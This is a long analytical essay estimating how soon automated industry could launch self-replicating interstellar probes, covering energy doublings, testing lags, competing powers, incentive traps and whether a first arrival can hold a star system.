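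The six-hour figure is also a measure of energy, not of how long the launches would take. Launching 1.5 billion probes in six hours would require 70,000 launches a second, and at 100,000 g about 29 million probes would be accelerating at any moment, in every direction. In the fission row, most of the galaxies are several billion years away at 0.5c, so probes sent to them would arrive with little usable fuel because uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years. Neither problem affects a single launch to a nearby star.

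The energy needed to bring a given mass to a given speed is the most certain figure here, because particle accelerators confirm the formula every day, but no comparable evidence supports the mass estimates. Fission is the most mature of the three engines, yet in 2025 the US military's research agency, DARPA, dropped its plan to fly a nuclear rocket. Breaking Defense's *DARPA's DRACO nuclear propulsion project roars no more* (2025) quotes an official saying that cheap launches had made the rocket's extra efficiency less valuable. Rockets of that type expel hydrogen at about 9 kilometres a second, while Armstrong and Sandberg's fission engine would have to expel its exhaust at 12,000. Nobody has flown a fusion engine, and physicists have made only billionths of a gram of antimatter. The fastest spacecraft so far, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reached 0.0006c by falling towards the Sun.

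## How long from automated industry to a first launch

The delay between full automation and a first launch has three parts: the slow first years of growth, the doublings that follow, and a set of lags that extra industry does little to shorten. These lags are the time it takes to design the probe, test it, move equipment into place and build the launcher. Together they give

$$\text{delay} = S + (N-2)\,D + F$$

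$N$ is the number of times the power supply has to double from today's $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, $D$ is the doubling time and $F$ is the sum of the fixed lags. $S$ is the start-up time, which covers the first two doublings. Binder expects electricity to double in four years and again in two more, so $S$ is six years.

The results below rest on these assumptions:

- The clock starts at full automation, with power use at today's level.
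- After the first two doublings, growth keeps up a constant pace, first on Earth and then in space.
- The sender spends a tenth of one year's energy on the launch, and the launcher is 50 per cent efficient.
- The probes are Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion type, which fly at 0.8c and carry a replicator of either 30 grams or 500 tonnes.
- The galaxy has 100 billion stars, and each gets one probe with a 30-gram replicator.
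- A full swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power.
- The fixed lags add up to ten years, none of which overlap with growth.

Ten years is a round-number guess. The last three columns show the delay in years for three doubling times, and changing the guess would change every entry in them by the same number of years.

| Target | Power needed (watts) | Doublings | Two years | One year | One month |
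|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe, 30-gram replicator | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 | 22 | 19 | 16 |
| One probe, 500-tonne replicator | 1 × 10²² | 28.8 | 70 | 43 | 18 |
| A probe to every star in the galaxy | 6 × 10²⁵ | 41.4 | 95 | 55 | 19 |
| A full swarm | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 42.5 | 97 | 57 | 19 |

The replicator's mass and the doubling time account for most of the spread. Increasing the mass from 30 grams to 500 tonnes adds 24 doublings, which take 48 years at the slowest pace and two years at the fastest. The doubling time hardly matters for the light probe, which needs fewer than three doublings after the start-up period, but it changes the heavy probe's delay by a factor of almost four.

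A first launch could come before a full swarm is complete. The light probe needs less than 1/200 of the power that Earth absorbs from the Sun, so waste heat would not rule it out even if all the power were generated on the ground. The heavy probe needs industry in space, but only about 1/13,000 of a full swarm's power. If industry doubles once a year, it could launch about 14 years before the swarm is complete.

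Launching a probe to every star within five weeks takes nearly half the power of a full swarm. Spreading the launches over ten years would take a hundredth of that power, or between six and seven fewer doublings. If the first few probes can copy themselves, there is no need to launch that many from home.

Two of the assumptions are optimistic. In the one-month column, industry starts doubling every month right after its first six years, but Binder's own estimate for a redesigned economy is a doubling every four to eight months. Industry in space would also start very small. Starting from one square kilometre of collectors, as Armstrong and Sandberg did for Mercury, it would need about 13 doublings just to match humanity's present power use. This could lengthen the times in the last three rows by as much as 13 years at one doubling a year, or about a year at one a month. The delay would be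 shorter if factories in space started growing while industry on Earth was still doubling.

### Cheaper and more expensive first launches

The table fixes the speed at 0.8c, which makes the heavy probe look harder to launch than it has to be. At 0.1c, the heavy probe would need no more energy than the light probe does at 0.8c.

*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, a blog post from June 2026, describes another way to send a heavy machine. Its probe weighs about 50 tonnes, nearly all of it shielding and support systems around a payload of about a tonne. The probe would travel at 0.9c and do most of its braking with a magnetic sail, so it would not need a rocket's enormous mass of fuel. The post assumes the senders already control most of their star's output, because they launch trillions of probes over thousands of years. But a single probe would take only as much energy as the world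 now uses in about 18 years, which a civilisation could spare after seven or eight doublings.

These comparisons all assume that the sender can save up energy for five weeks and release it all at launch, which may be unrealistic. At 100,000 g, the light probe reaches 0.8c in about seven minutes, during which the launcher would draw nearly 8,000 times the power in the first row of the table. Storing that energy in batteries that hold a megajoule per kilogram, roughly the capacity of today's lithium batteries, would take almost two trillion tonnes of them, about 1,000 times the mass of steel the world makes in a year.

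A sender could use power as the collectors produce it and accelerate the probe more gently. The last column below shows how many doublings that takes at 1,000 g.

| Probe | Launch energy, in years of present world use | Doublings if stored for five weeks | Doublings if nothing is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-gram replicator at 0.5c | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| 30-gram replicator at 0.8c | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 500-tonne replicator at 0.1c | 2.4 | 5 | 15 |
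| 50-tonne probe with a magnetic sail at 0.9c | 18 | 7 to 8 | 13 |
| 500-tonne replicator at 0.5c | 15,000 | 17 | 25 |
| 500-tonne replicator at 0.8c | 48 million | 29 | 35 |

At one doubling a year, most of these launches would happen six to ten years later without storage. A laser could avoid the problem by pushing the light probe at only 13 g for the whole five weeks, but it would have to keep its beam on the sail out to more than 3,000 times the distance from Earth to the Sun.

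The launch in the first row needs almost no growth. The world's present power supply would be nearly enough to send a 30-gram replicator with a fusion brake off at half the speed of light. The obstacle is building a working machine, and no number of doublings guarantees that anyone can.

### Why fixed lags come to dominate

The fixed lags make up less than a fifth of the time to a full swarm with yearly doublings, but half with monthly doublings. Most of the rest of the time in the monthly case is start-up time. Cutting the doubling time from a month to a week would bring the full swarm forward by less than three years, while halving the fixed lags would bring it forward by five.

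Some of the lags are due to distance. The launcher in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* is up to hundreds of times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun, to limit the probe's acceleration to hundreds of g. The post suggests that it could be a chain of separate stations, each of which switches on as the probe passes. The Voyager 1 spacecraft travels about 3.6 Earth–Sun distances a year. At that speed, the farthest station of a launcher 200 Earth–Sun distances long would take 56 years to get into position. Ships ten times faster would cut this to under six years, but using more ships of the same speed would not shorten it.

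Fuel could cause a similar delay. Armstrong and Sandberg's light probe would carry about eight tonnes of tritium, while the world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms. Breeding more would require building reactors first. Helium-3, the other main candidate, would probably have to come from a planet such as Uranus if large amounts were needed, and Voyager 2 took eight and a half years to get there. Centauri Dreams reports that the designers of Icarus, a later fusion starship study, chose pure deuterium because helium-3 was unavailable, even though deuterium produces far more neutrons.

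Testing is the hardest lag to shorten. A probe sent to the nearest star at 0.8c would arrive after 5.3 years, and its first report would take another 4.2 years to come back, so the sender would wait nine and a half years to learn whether the mission had worked. At 0.1c the wait would be more than 46 years. If each design depended on the results of the last, three rounds of testing would take almost 30 years even at 0.8c.

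Engineers could test many parts separately and much sooner. At 0.8c, a probe covers a hundred times the distance from Earth to the Sun in about 17 hours, and a flight that long would show whether it survives the launch and keeps its antenna pointed home. Ground tests with particle beams could imitate years of radiation in weeks. A magnetic sail is harder to test because even a heavy probe with a good sail needs roughly a light-year to slow down. One trial would take more than two years, including the time for the signal to return. The replicator also has to start up after years of cold and radiation, using rock that nobody has sampled. Engineers could test it on asteroid rock, but that would not show whether it still works after years in transit.

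AI would shorten the design work far more than the flights. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, and they allow for fixed lags of a few years before extra AI research leads to new technology. They also think a huge supply of AI researchers would learn much more from each experiment, by planning it better and analysing the results in more depth. That might reduce three rounds of flight tests to one, but the probe in the remaining test would take as long as before to report back.

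Senders could also make up for limited testing by launching more probes. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* proposes 100 to 1,000 per galaxy, because the hardware would have to last billions of years and many probes would be lost on the way. Spare probes help against random losses, such as a collision with a large grain of dust, but not against a fault that every probe shares, such as a faulty valve.

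Much of the ten years of testing could happen while industry is still growing, but the table doesn't account for this overlap. If the heavy probe needs 29 yearly doublings, its designers have decades to finish their tests before enough power is available, and the delay might be close to 33 years instead of 43. The light probe leaves much less time for testing during growth, and with monthly doublings neither probe leaves much. The faster industry grows, the more output a sender gives up by testing, and the stronger the temptation to launch an untested probe.

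### How a lead grows or shrinks

Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start gives one rival four times the other's production. If both have the same growth rate, start-up time and fixed lags, the leader also reaches every target in the first table two years earlier.

A rival that doubles faster will eventually catch up. If the leader starts $L$ years earlier and doubles every $D_1$ years, while the rival doubles every $D_2$ years, they draw level after the leader has completed

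$$N^* = \frac{L}{D_1 - D_2}$$

doublings. Suppose the leader has a two-year lead and doubles every 12 months. A rival that doubles every 11 months needs 24 years from the leader's start to catch up, one that doubles every nine months needs eight years, and one that doubles every six months needs four.

The replicator's mass therefore affects who could launch first as well as when, because a faster growth rate matters more relative to a head start when the target is more doublings away. Against the nine-month rival, the leader stays ahead for eight doublings, so it would have the energy for a light probe first, which takes only five. But the rival would have the energy for a 500-tonne replicator at 0.8c about five years before the leader did.

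An economy can grow faster by consuming less. By Binder's estimates, an economy that reinvests everything doubles in about a year, and one that reinvests half doubles in 20 months. If the leader reinvested half and the rival everything, the rival would erase a two-year lead within three years of starting. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian countries might reinvest more of their output, or care less about environmental rules, and so pull away from democracies during an industrial explosion, perhaps decisively.

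Because of fixed lags, a rival with less industry but a finished, tested probe could launch before a bigger power that was still designing one. If these lags make up most of the delay, skipping a four-year test programme would save more time than almost any realistic increase in industrial growth.

In a forum writer's reconstruction of Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm model, the first mover's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years and about 150 times after five. If the leader began with $500 million, a rival who noticed after four years would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, and might be unable to launch that much hardware at any price. The $40 billion figure assumes that the rival buys the same equipment as the leader. Four years of progress could make the equipment much cheaper and better, especially if the rival can copy a design that already works.

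A reader of the post accepted that a one-year gap would be decisive but thought this made such gaps unlikely, because anyone with the technology would know how much a year's delay mattered and wouldn't choose to wait. The writer replied that a weaker power might still get ahead by moving into space while stronger ones used their resources for growth and security at home. Both arguments seem right but incomplete. Rivals would start at about the same time if they had the same technology, but they might not have it, and they might not make space their priority.

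Forethought's 2026 podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, with Tom Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack, discusses four advantages for whoever industrialises the solar system first:

- scarce orbital slots
- more chances to iterate
- experience with robots in space
- mass that never has to be launched from Earth

More chances to iterate may be the most durable of these advantages, because a rival can't shorten the fixed lags by building more factories. A power that has run factories on asteroids for five years knows which bearings fail in the fifth year, and a latecomer must either wait as long to find out or steal the results. Mass already in space helps most at the beginning, when the rival has no working seed factory of its own and must lift by rocket what the leader can make from lunar or asteroid rock. Once the rival has a seed factory, the leader's advantage is an ordinary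 lead in years, which a faster-growing rival can erase.

The same episode considers whether SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its large Starship rocket is flying. A single rival with the other 1 per cent would be between six and seven doublings behind. If it doubled its capacity every nine months and the United States every 12, it would take about 20 years to catch up. But rockets are a tiny part of any large economy, so a country with more industry on Earth could shift factories into making them and close the gap much sooner. The episode also discusses whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. It might for a few years, if the leader used that time to build industry that no longer needed rockets, since a lead in rockets alone would be much easier to lose.

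### Published dates

Very few people have put a date on any of this, and those who have are mostly dating different events.

The forum writer thinks construction of a solar swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AI becomes capable enough. The same writer estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years, which puts completion between 2055 and 2120. The writer doesn't date a first launch to another star, but expects most of the competition to be over before then.

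Olson dates the launch to "some time late this century". His reasons are that the probe needs no exotic physics, that insects show small self-copying machines are possible, and that engineers were already working on laser-driven craft. He expects the biggest breakthroughs to come in self-replicating machines and artificial life. All of this would fit 2060 or 2200 equally well, so it doesn't determine a date. The argument from laser-driven craft has also weakened, because Breakthrough Starshot, which he cites as in active development, is now on hold.

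In The Spectator in 2022, the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that he expected giant robotic fabricators to build solar collectors in space this century. This would be an early step towards a swarm, but he did not say whether the fabricators could copy themselves or how fast they would multiply.

More recent work avoids dates. In an August 2026 essay, Binder remarks that nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* gives an order of events but no start date, and finds little reason to hurry. It estimates that the expansion of space carries roughly one galaxy a year out of reach, from a total of billions. A civilisation with no rivals could therefore wait a thousand years and lose only about a thousand galaxies. Almost all the pressure to launch early comes from the fear that somebody else will launch first.

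Binder's two years can serve as starting points for the delays calculated above, if full automation arrives at the same time as that kind of AI:

| Target and doubling time | Full automation in 2030 | Full automation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 30-gram replicator, one month | 2046 | 2066 |
| 30-gram replicator, one year | 2049 | 2069 |
| 500-tonne replicator, one month | 2048 | 2068 |
| 500-tonne replicator, one year | 2073 | 2093 |
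| 500-tonne replicator, two years | 2100 | 2120 |

Olson's date fits a heavy replicator and yearly doublings, though he didn't arrive at it that way. The forum writer's range for the start of a swarm is also reasonable on these figures. At one doubling a year, growth on Earth would reach the heat limit 10 to 12 years after full automation, between 2040 and 2062, and by then there would be a strong reason to move industry into space.

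A launch in the 2040s would require almost everything to go right. Two of the three dates in that decade depend on a 30-gram replicator, which may be impossible, and the third, for the 500-tonne replicator, requires industry to double every month for more than two years. For the light probe, the 20-year uncertainty about when full automation arrives is as large as the entire delay between full automation and launch.

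## Whether the first launch arrives first

A power that launched in the 2040s could still lose the race, because a faster probe might leave later and pass its probe on the way. Sandberg's *Space races* gives the condition for this. If the first probe flies at speed $v_1$ and the later one at a higher speed $v_2$, the later one reaches a target at distance $d$ first when

$$d\left(\frac{1}{v_1} - \frac{1}{v_2}\right) > \text{head start}$$

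A probe at 0.5c takes two years to cover a light year and a probe at 0.8c takes 15 months, so the faster one gains nine months, or 0.75 years, per light year. It makes up a five-year head start in $5/0.75$, or about 6.7 light years. Only Alpha Centauri, Barnard's Star and a pair of brown dwarfs are closer than that.

| Distance of target | Early probe (0.5c) arrives | Later probe (0.8c) arrives | Who is first |
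|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years (nearest star) | year 8.5 | year 10.3 | early probe, by 1.8 years |
| 6 light years (Barnard's Star) | year 12 | year 12.5 | early probe, by six months |
| 10 light years | year 20 | year 17.5 | later probe, by 2.5 years |
| 100 light years | year 200 | year 130 | later probe, by 70 years |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda galaxy) | year 5 million | year 3.1 million | later probe, by 1.9 million years |

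A later probe arrives first if it is faster by a fraction greater than the head start divided by its own travel time. On long journeys that fraction is tiny. *Space races* calculates that over a billion light years, at close to the speed of light, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a one-year delay. For a probe at 0.99c, that gain requires about six parts in 100 million more launch energy. Small differences in drag from gas along the way could outweigh such a gain, so who left first would have almost no bearing on who arrived first at a distant galaxy.

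The rival needs time to build up the energy for a faster launch. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion brakes, launching a 30-gram replicator at 0.8c takes about 3,000 times as much energy as launching it at 0.5c, so the rival's energy supply must double nearly 12 times. Suppose both sides had just enough energy for a 0.5c launch when the first probe left. If supply doubled every year, the rival could launch at 0.8c about 12 years later and would overtake the first probe only beyond 16 light years. If it doubled every month, the rival could launch within a year and arrive first even at the nearest star.

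### How long to wait

If faster probes keep becoming possible, a sender might never find a good moment to leave. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an "incentive trap" and showed that there is a way out of it. Suppose the journey would take $\tau_0$ years at today's best speed, and that speed doubles every $h$ years. Someone who waits $t$ years before leaving arrives after

$$t + \frac{\tau_0}{2^{t/h}}$$

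years in total. At first, each year of waiting saves more than a year of travel. Later it saves less, because little travel time is left to save. The total is smallest when the journey itself would take $h/\ln 2$, or about 1.44 doubling times.

Kennedy's example is a trip of six light years to Barnard's Star. According to Centauri Dreams, he started from a speed of 150 kilometres a second and had it double every 100 years:

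| Years of waiting | Speed at departure (km/s) | Years of travel | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 500 | 4,800 | 375 | 875 |
| 638 | 12,500 | 144 | 782 |
| 800 | 38,400 | 47 | 847 |

Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his rounded answer of a wait of about 635 years and a journey of 145, assuming growth of 1.4 per cent a year. That rate makes sense if it refers to energy. At these velocities energy rises with the square of speed, so 1.4 per cent annual growth in energy would double the speed about every 100 years.

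Kennedy (2013) explains in *The Wait Calculation* that a probe that departs at the minimum arrives before one that departs earlier or later. In a comment on the Centauri Dreams article, he warned that a group that leaves at the wrong time could arrive last. But a probe that leaves at the minimum is safe only from being overtaken by rivals whose technology improves at the same rate. A rival whose technology improves faster has a different best departure date and may still overtake it.

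Whether the first probe launched is the first to arrive depends heavily on how quickly top speeds grow. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) compares a steam locomotive of 1804, which managed about one metre a second, with the Voyager 1 spacecraft at 17 kilometres a second. That is 14 doublings in 211 years, or one every 15 years. At that pace, waiting for a faster probe no longer brings an earlier arrival once the trip takes less than about 22 years. The trend is a poor guide to the future, because nothing has yet left the solar system faster than Voyager 1, which launched in 1977. Heller partly concedes the weakness by warning that small changes in the growth rate have dramatic effects.

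Heller's more useful result extends the calculation to speeds near that of light, where energy can keep doubling but speed can't. He finds that each star has a best launch speed, which doesn't depend on when the growth began. It is about 0.2c for Alpha Centauri and 0.57c for a star 16.6 light years away. If probes could already fly at 0.2c and kept improving at the historical rate, the best time to leave would be immediately for Alpha Centauri, after 13 years for Sirius and after 25 years for the farther star. A well-planned race would therefore involve many launches, starting with the nearest targets.

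Heller assumed that the energy available for each probe doubles every seven and a half years. Putting the growth rates of automated industry into his formula gives much higher speeds:

| Energy for each probe doubles every | Best launch speed, nearest star | Best launch speed, star 100 light years away |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 years | 0.19c | 0.93c |
| 2 years | 0.56c | 0.98c |
| 1 year | 0.76c | 0.99c |
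| 1 month | 0.98c | 0.999c |

These speeds assume that the probe's mass is fixed. With a braking rocket, the mass climbs steeply as speed rises, so the best speeds would be lower. Even so, an industrial explosion makes it a mistake to rush out a slow probe. At one doubling a month, a later, faster probe would soon overtake one launched at 0.5c on the way to almost any destination. Kennedy similarly thinks that the "Singularity", a supposed runaway acceleration of technology, would probably create incentive traps instead of removing them.

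A reader of the Centauri Dreams article objected to waiting because the fast machines will never arrive unless somebody builds and buys the slow ones. This objection is weaker against waiting for energy, which automated industry would produce for other reasons, than against waiting for a better probe. Nobody needs a magnetic sail or a replicator that survives decades of cold except to send one to another star, so a power that waited for these without testing any would be waiting for its rivals to develop them.

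### Two rivals with unequal resources

Kennedy and Heller ask when to leave, while Sandberg, in *Space races*, asks who wins if two groups leave the same place at the same time, each trying to claim as much as possible. He assumes that both groups have reached the end of technological progress, can turn matter completely into energy, and have equally good probes. He also assumes that neither can take a place the other has claimed, because the owner would destroy its resources sooner than surrender them.

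If each side also knows what the other is doing, the side with more resources wins every target it wants. It sends probes of the same mass to the same places and uses its extra energy to make them faster.

The weaker side would naturally respond by sending fewer, faster probes. Suppose one side has 80 per cent of the energy and the other 20. If both aim at every target, each of the stronger side's probes gets four times as much energy. But if the weaker side aims at slightly fewer than a quarter of the targets, its probes are slightly faster than the stronger side's and reach all of those targets first. The stronger side can prevent this if it knows which targets to defend, by moving energy to the probes sent there and giving up or delaying others.

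The weaker side can therefore gain by picking its targets at random and keeping the choice secret, because the stronger side then can't concentrate its energy on the right ones. The stronger side could vary its own speeds at random too, which would reduce the weaker side's winnings but not to zero. So the result that the richer side takes everything depends on full information as much as on wealth. A sender may or may not be able to hide a launch, but it could conceal its choice of target more easily than a giant laser.

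Extra resources also stop making a probe faster near the speed limit that dust and radiation set for its type. Once both sides can reach that speed, the stronger side can't outrun the weaker one to any target, so the earlier launch wins unless the probe fails on the way. Sandberg expects this to tempt groups to launch first, and to launch probes that will probably fail, since a rival's probe may fail too. He compares such probes to lottery tickets. The stronger side can still launch more of them, and can use its surplus on safe targets while forcing the weaker side to gamble on risky ones.

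Before anyone reaches the limit, a group with more resources should wait as long as its probes are still getting much faster, so well-informed rivals might all hold back until technology stops improving. The stronger side would then win, so the weaker side has a reason to launch earlier and in secret, even though a later probe might overtake its own. It would be betting that the stronger side won't notice in time or won't think the target worth a chase.

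Of these assumptions, equal technology is the least realistic for the next century. An earlier launch, a better brake or a tougher replicator could outweigh a fourfold difference in energy. Sandberg's assumption that matter is converted perfectly into energy affects the ranking less, because poorer engines would slow both sides and the side with more energy would still be ahead.

### Collecting resources first

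A group that starts behind can also try to overtake its rival in resources. In an example from *Space races*, two rivals want to reach targets 200 light years away. The first has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources, launches at once at 0.83c and arrives in 240 years. The second can reach only 0.55c, so a direct flight would take 361 years.

The second rival instead spreads outwards at 0.55c and takes over whatever lies nearby. Space around the Sun holds about 0.004 solar systems' worth of material per cubic light year. Because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, the haul after $t$ years is

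$$\frac{4\pi}{3} \times 0.004 \times (0.55\,t)^3$$

solar systems. After 12 years that comes to almost five. The rival then spends it all on one dash to the targets at nearly 0.99c. In total it takes 214 years and arrives 26 years ahead of the side that started with four times its resources. If it gathers for less than seven years, it doesn't have enough energy to win. If it gathers for more than 40, the first side's lead is too great for even a probe at the speed of light to close.

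According to a footnote, the calculation assumes that the rival can use new material as soon as the material arrives, but Sandberg and Armstrong had earlier estimated that this would take about 40 years. With that delay, gathering material first would be slower over 200 light years, taking at least 247 years (7 of gathering, 40 of building and at least 200 of flight) against 240 for the direct route. By the same formula, gathering first would arrive sooner only beyond about 275 light years, instead of about 60.

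The minimum distance at which this strategy works therefore depends on how quickly a probe can turn a new star system into a launch base. If factories there could double every month, the delay might be a few years. If they grew as slowly as Freitas's replicator, which needed 500 years, gathering would be useless for any target within a couple of thousand light years.

The example also assumes that the first side plays carelessly. Sandberg calls that side's choice a "major strategic mistake", because it could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars, claimed them, and then launched for the distant targets. At 0.83c it would reach the nearest star in about five years, while its rival would need almost eight. A stronger side that played well would win the gathering stage too. The example does show that flying past nearby resources to get a head start on distant ones is a bad plan for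 either side.

### Whether to secure the solar system first

The nearest resources are in our own solar system. The forum writer who rebuilt Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm model divides the contest for the future into three stages: control of Earth, of the Sun's energy, and of the galaxy. They guess that about 70 per cent of the outcome will depend on the first stage, 30 per cent on the second, and almost none on the third.

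The case for the second stage over the third rests on a hypothetical contest around 2040. One actor sends a craft to Alpha Centauri to build a solar swarm there, and the other builds a swarm at home. The home swarm is cheaper to start and supplies the energy for thousands of interstellar probes sooner. If a laser is pushing the other side's craft, the home swarm's owner can also block the beam so that the craft never gets up to speed. If the craft needs a laser to slow down, blocking that beam would make it fly past its target.

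Such interference works against a launcher that runs for weeks, but a coilgun accelerating a probe at 100,000 times Earth's gravity would need only seven minutes. After that, a probe with its own brakes wouldn't need help from home. A light replicator, if anyone can build one, might also leave long before a swarm exists. The argument from energy is stronger. Suppose a probe leaves at 0.5c and the owner of a swarm launches one at 0.9c ten years later. The later probe overtakes the first at about 11 light years, so the early sender would reach perhaps a dozen star systems first, and the swarm's owner could reach the rest of the galaxy first.

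Another forum user has the opposite worry, arguing that rivals would have to launch as soon as they could build probes that fly nearly as fast as physics allows, because waiting longer would lose time without adding speed. The user expects building such probes to take less time than deciding what to do with other galaxies. The probes would then carry goals that their senders might reject after more thought, and the race would consume computing power that could have gone into that thinking. The user concedes that a side with a comfortable lead could wait a while, and that a latecomer would still get a share of the galaxies.

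These arguments apply to different periods. While probe speeds are still rising quickly, building up power at home is usually better than leaving early. Once speeds level off, the pressure to leave becomes severe, because a lead of even a day would win every target that the first sender's probes reach safely. This holds only if the rivals' speeds are very nearly equal. Over 100 light years, a one-year lead survives only if the rival's probe is no more than about 1 per cent faster. Small differences in speed matter more over longer distances, so travelling nearly as fast as physics allows is enough to protect a lead in a race to nearby stars but far from enough in a race to other galaxies.

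### Selection at the frontier

So far each side has been a single sender with a plan. In Hanson's model of colonists and their seeds, selection for speed takes over from any such plan after many generations. The number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found is

$$G = \frac{R}{C \times A}$$

where $R$ is what it has to spend, $C$ is the cost of each seed, and $A$ is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Waiting longer raises $R$. Flying faster raises $C$, and flying farther raises $A$.

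If one colony at the edge of settled space waits until it can found ten new colonies, while its neighbour launches earlier and founds only two, the neighbour's offspring will be farther ahead. They will reach the next free stars first and keep them. As long as a colony can give up some offspring for extra speed, its descendants will overtake those of colonies that wait longer. The process stops only when $G$ has fallen to 1 and a colony has no more offspring to give up.

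Survival in flight becomes extremely valuable under this pressure. If only one in a trillion ordinary seeds gets through, a seed that suffers damage at half the rate gets through one time in a million, and halving the rate again raises that to one in a thousand. Colonists would therefore spend up to a million times the resources on a seed that is twice as tough. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

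Selection can shape behaviour at the frontier only if colonists differ in what they want or change over time, each colony is free to act on its own, and the wave travels far enough. Hanson (2008) emphasises the second condition most, arguing that frontier behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Giving replicators fixed instructions and built-in checks against copying errors would be a kind of coordination. If those checks worked, selection would have little variety to act on.

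*Space races* also weakens the effect of selection in the model by reducing the number of generations. If probes hop five light years at a time, a wave takes about 20,000 generations to cross the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes two, with one launch to reach another galaxy and a second to reach every star in it, which is too few for selection to have much effect.

Long jumps are also faster. A probe that flies at 0.8c but stops for 20 years every five light years averages only 0.19c. One that flew straight to its target at 0.5c would be more than twice as fast. Colonists in Hanson's model can choose how far their seeds fly, so the model should favour long jumps wherever the risk of losing a probe is low. Short hops are better only if dust destroys most probes on long flights, if launch energy is scarce, or if making a copy at each stop takes very little time.

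Sandberg also doubts that a race has to use up the shared resources. By his figures, one solar system converted wholly into probes and energy could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes, at 0.96c, towards each of the $10^{22}$ stars in the reachable universe. The amount would be far smaller with fusion. But the waste in Hanson's model comes from repeating the race at every star, and long jumps avoid most of those repetitions.

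The expansion of space limits a probe launched at 0.5c to a range of about 4 billion light years. If it stops every billion years to build and launch a new probe, its descendants can reach about 7.5 billion light years. The farthest galaxies would therefore go to senders who accept a few extra generations of probes, though still far fewer than in Hanson's wave.

### Where an early lead lasts

No probe can travel faster than light, so some targets are out of reach of any pursuer, however rich. For a probe that flies at a fraction $v$ of light speed, a head start is safe within a distance of

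$$d = \text{head start} \times \frac{v}{1-v}$$

The table gives this distance in light years.

| Speed of early probe | 1-year head start | 5-year head start | 20-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.5c | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.8c | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.99c | 99 | 495 | 1,980 |

A probe at 0.1c needs a head start of 38 years to be sure of reaching the nearest star first. The heavy replicator, though easy to launch at that speed, is therefore a poor choice for a race unless the rival is decades behind. At 0.8c, a probe with a five-year head start is sure to arrive first at every star within 20 light years, or roughly 100 stars. At 0.99c, the same head start is enough for about two million stars, only one in 50,000 of those in the Milky Way.

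Beyond these distances, an early launch gives a lasting lead only if the rival can't go noticeably faster, either because it lacks the energy or because both sides have reached the same speed limit. Neither is likely in the first years of an industrial explosion, when new probes would still be getting faster. The sender with the fastest reliable probe around the time speeds level off is more likely than the earliest sender to reach most of the galaxy first.

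Galaxies at the edge of the reachable universe are an exception, because space is expanding and probes launched too late can never reach them. *Space races* notes that a group with a long enough head start can reach galaxies that others never will, even if its probes are slower. The gain is small, though. If only about one galaxy a year becomes unreachable, a century's head start would secure roughly 100.

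## Whether the first to arrive can keep a star system

Arriving first is worth little if a rival can destroy the settlement or crowd it out. On landing, a probe has only what it carried: a replicator weighing somewhere between 30 grams and 500 tonnes, its instructions, and perhaps a small workshop. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* expects long-range probes to carry raw material and make their own spare parts in flight, and the same equipment could start work on an asteroid. But help is light years away, and a single fault or impact could end the settlement.

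If a 500-tonne replicator's industry doubles every year, it grows to about 500,000 tonnes in ten years and 500 million tonnes in 20. After 43 years it could match the mass of a thin-film swarm that catches a thousandth of the star's light. A 30-gram replicator would need about 24 more years.

Suppose a rival lands an identical 500-tonne replicator ten years after the leader. The leader's industry is then larger by a factor of

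$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

The ratio holds until material or energy runs short. Both sides would have plenty at first, since the leader's 500,000 tonnes is about one part in five trillion of an asteroid belt like ours. A latecomer could easily find unused rock, so the leader would have to find and attack the latecomer to keep the system to itself.

### Attacks on a young settlement

A rival who only wants to stop the leader doesn't need to land anything. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator needs a 15-tonne rocket, mostly to slow down from 0.8c. With the same launch energy, a rival could send 1,500 ten-kilogram projectiles at that speed and let them hit without slowing down. Each would strike with the energy of about 140 megatons of TNT, nearly three times that of the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested. Destroying a settlement could therefore take much less launch energy than founding one.

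Fast projectiles also follow closely behind the light that reveals them. If the defender first sees one at a distance $d$, the warning time is

$$\frac{d}{v} - \frac{d}{c}$$

| Where the defender first sees it | 0.5c | 0.9c | 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, 10 light years away | 10 years | 13 months | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 Earth–Sun distances away | 6 days | 15 hours | 84 minutes |
| 30 Earth–Sun distances away (as far as Neptune) | 4 hours | 28 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

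Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, points out in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that the defender only has to push a projectile off course. If a projectile travelling at 0.9c were pushed sideways at six centimetres a second when it was as far away as Neptune, it would miss by a kilometre. The projectile could steer back, so the defender would also have to blind its sensors or damage its thrusters. Millidge expects large lasers to do this, but a factory in its first year wouldn't have such lasers.

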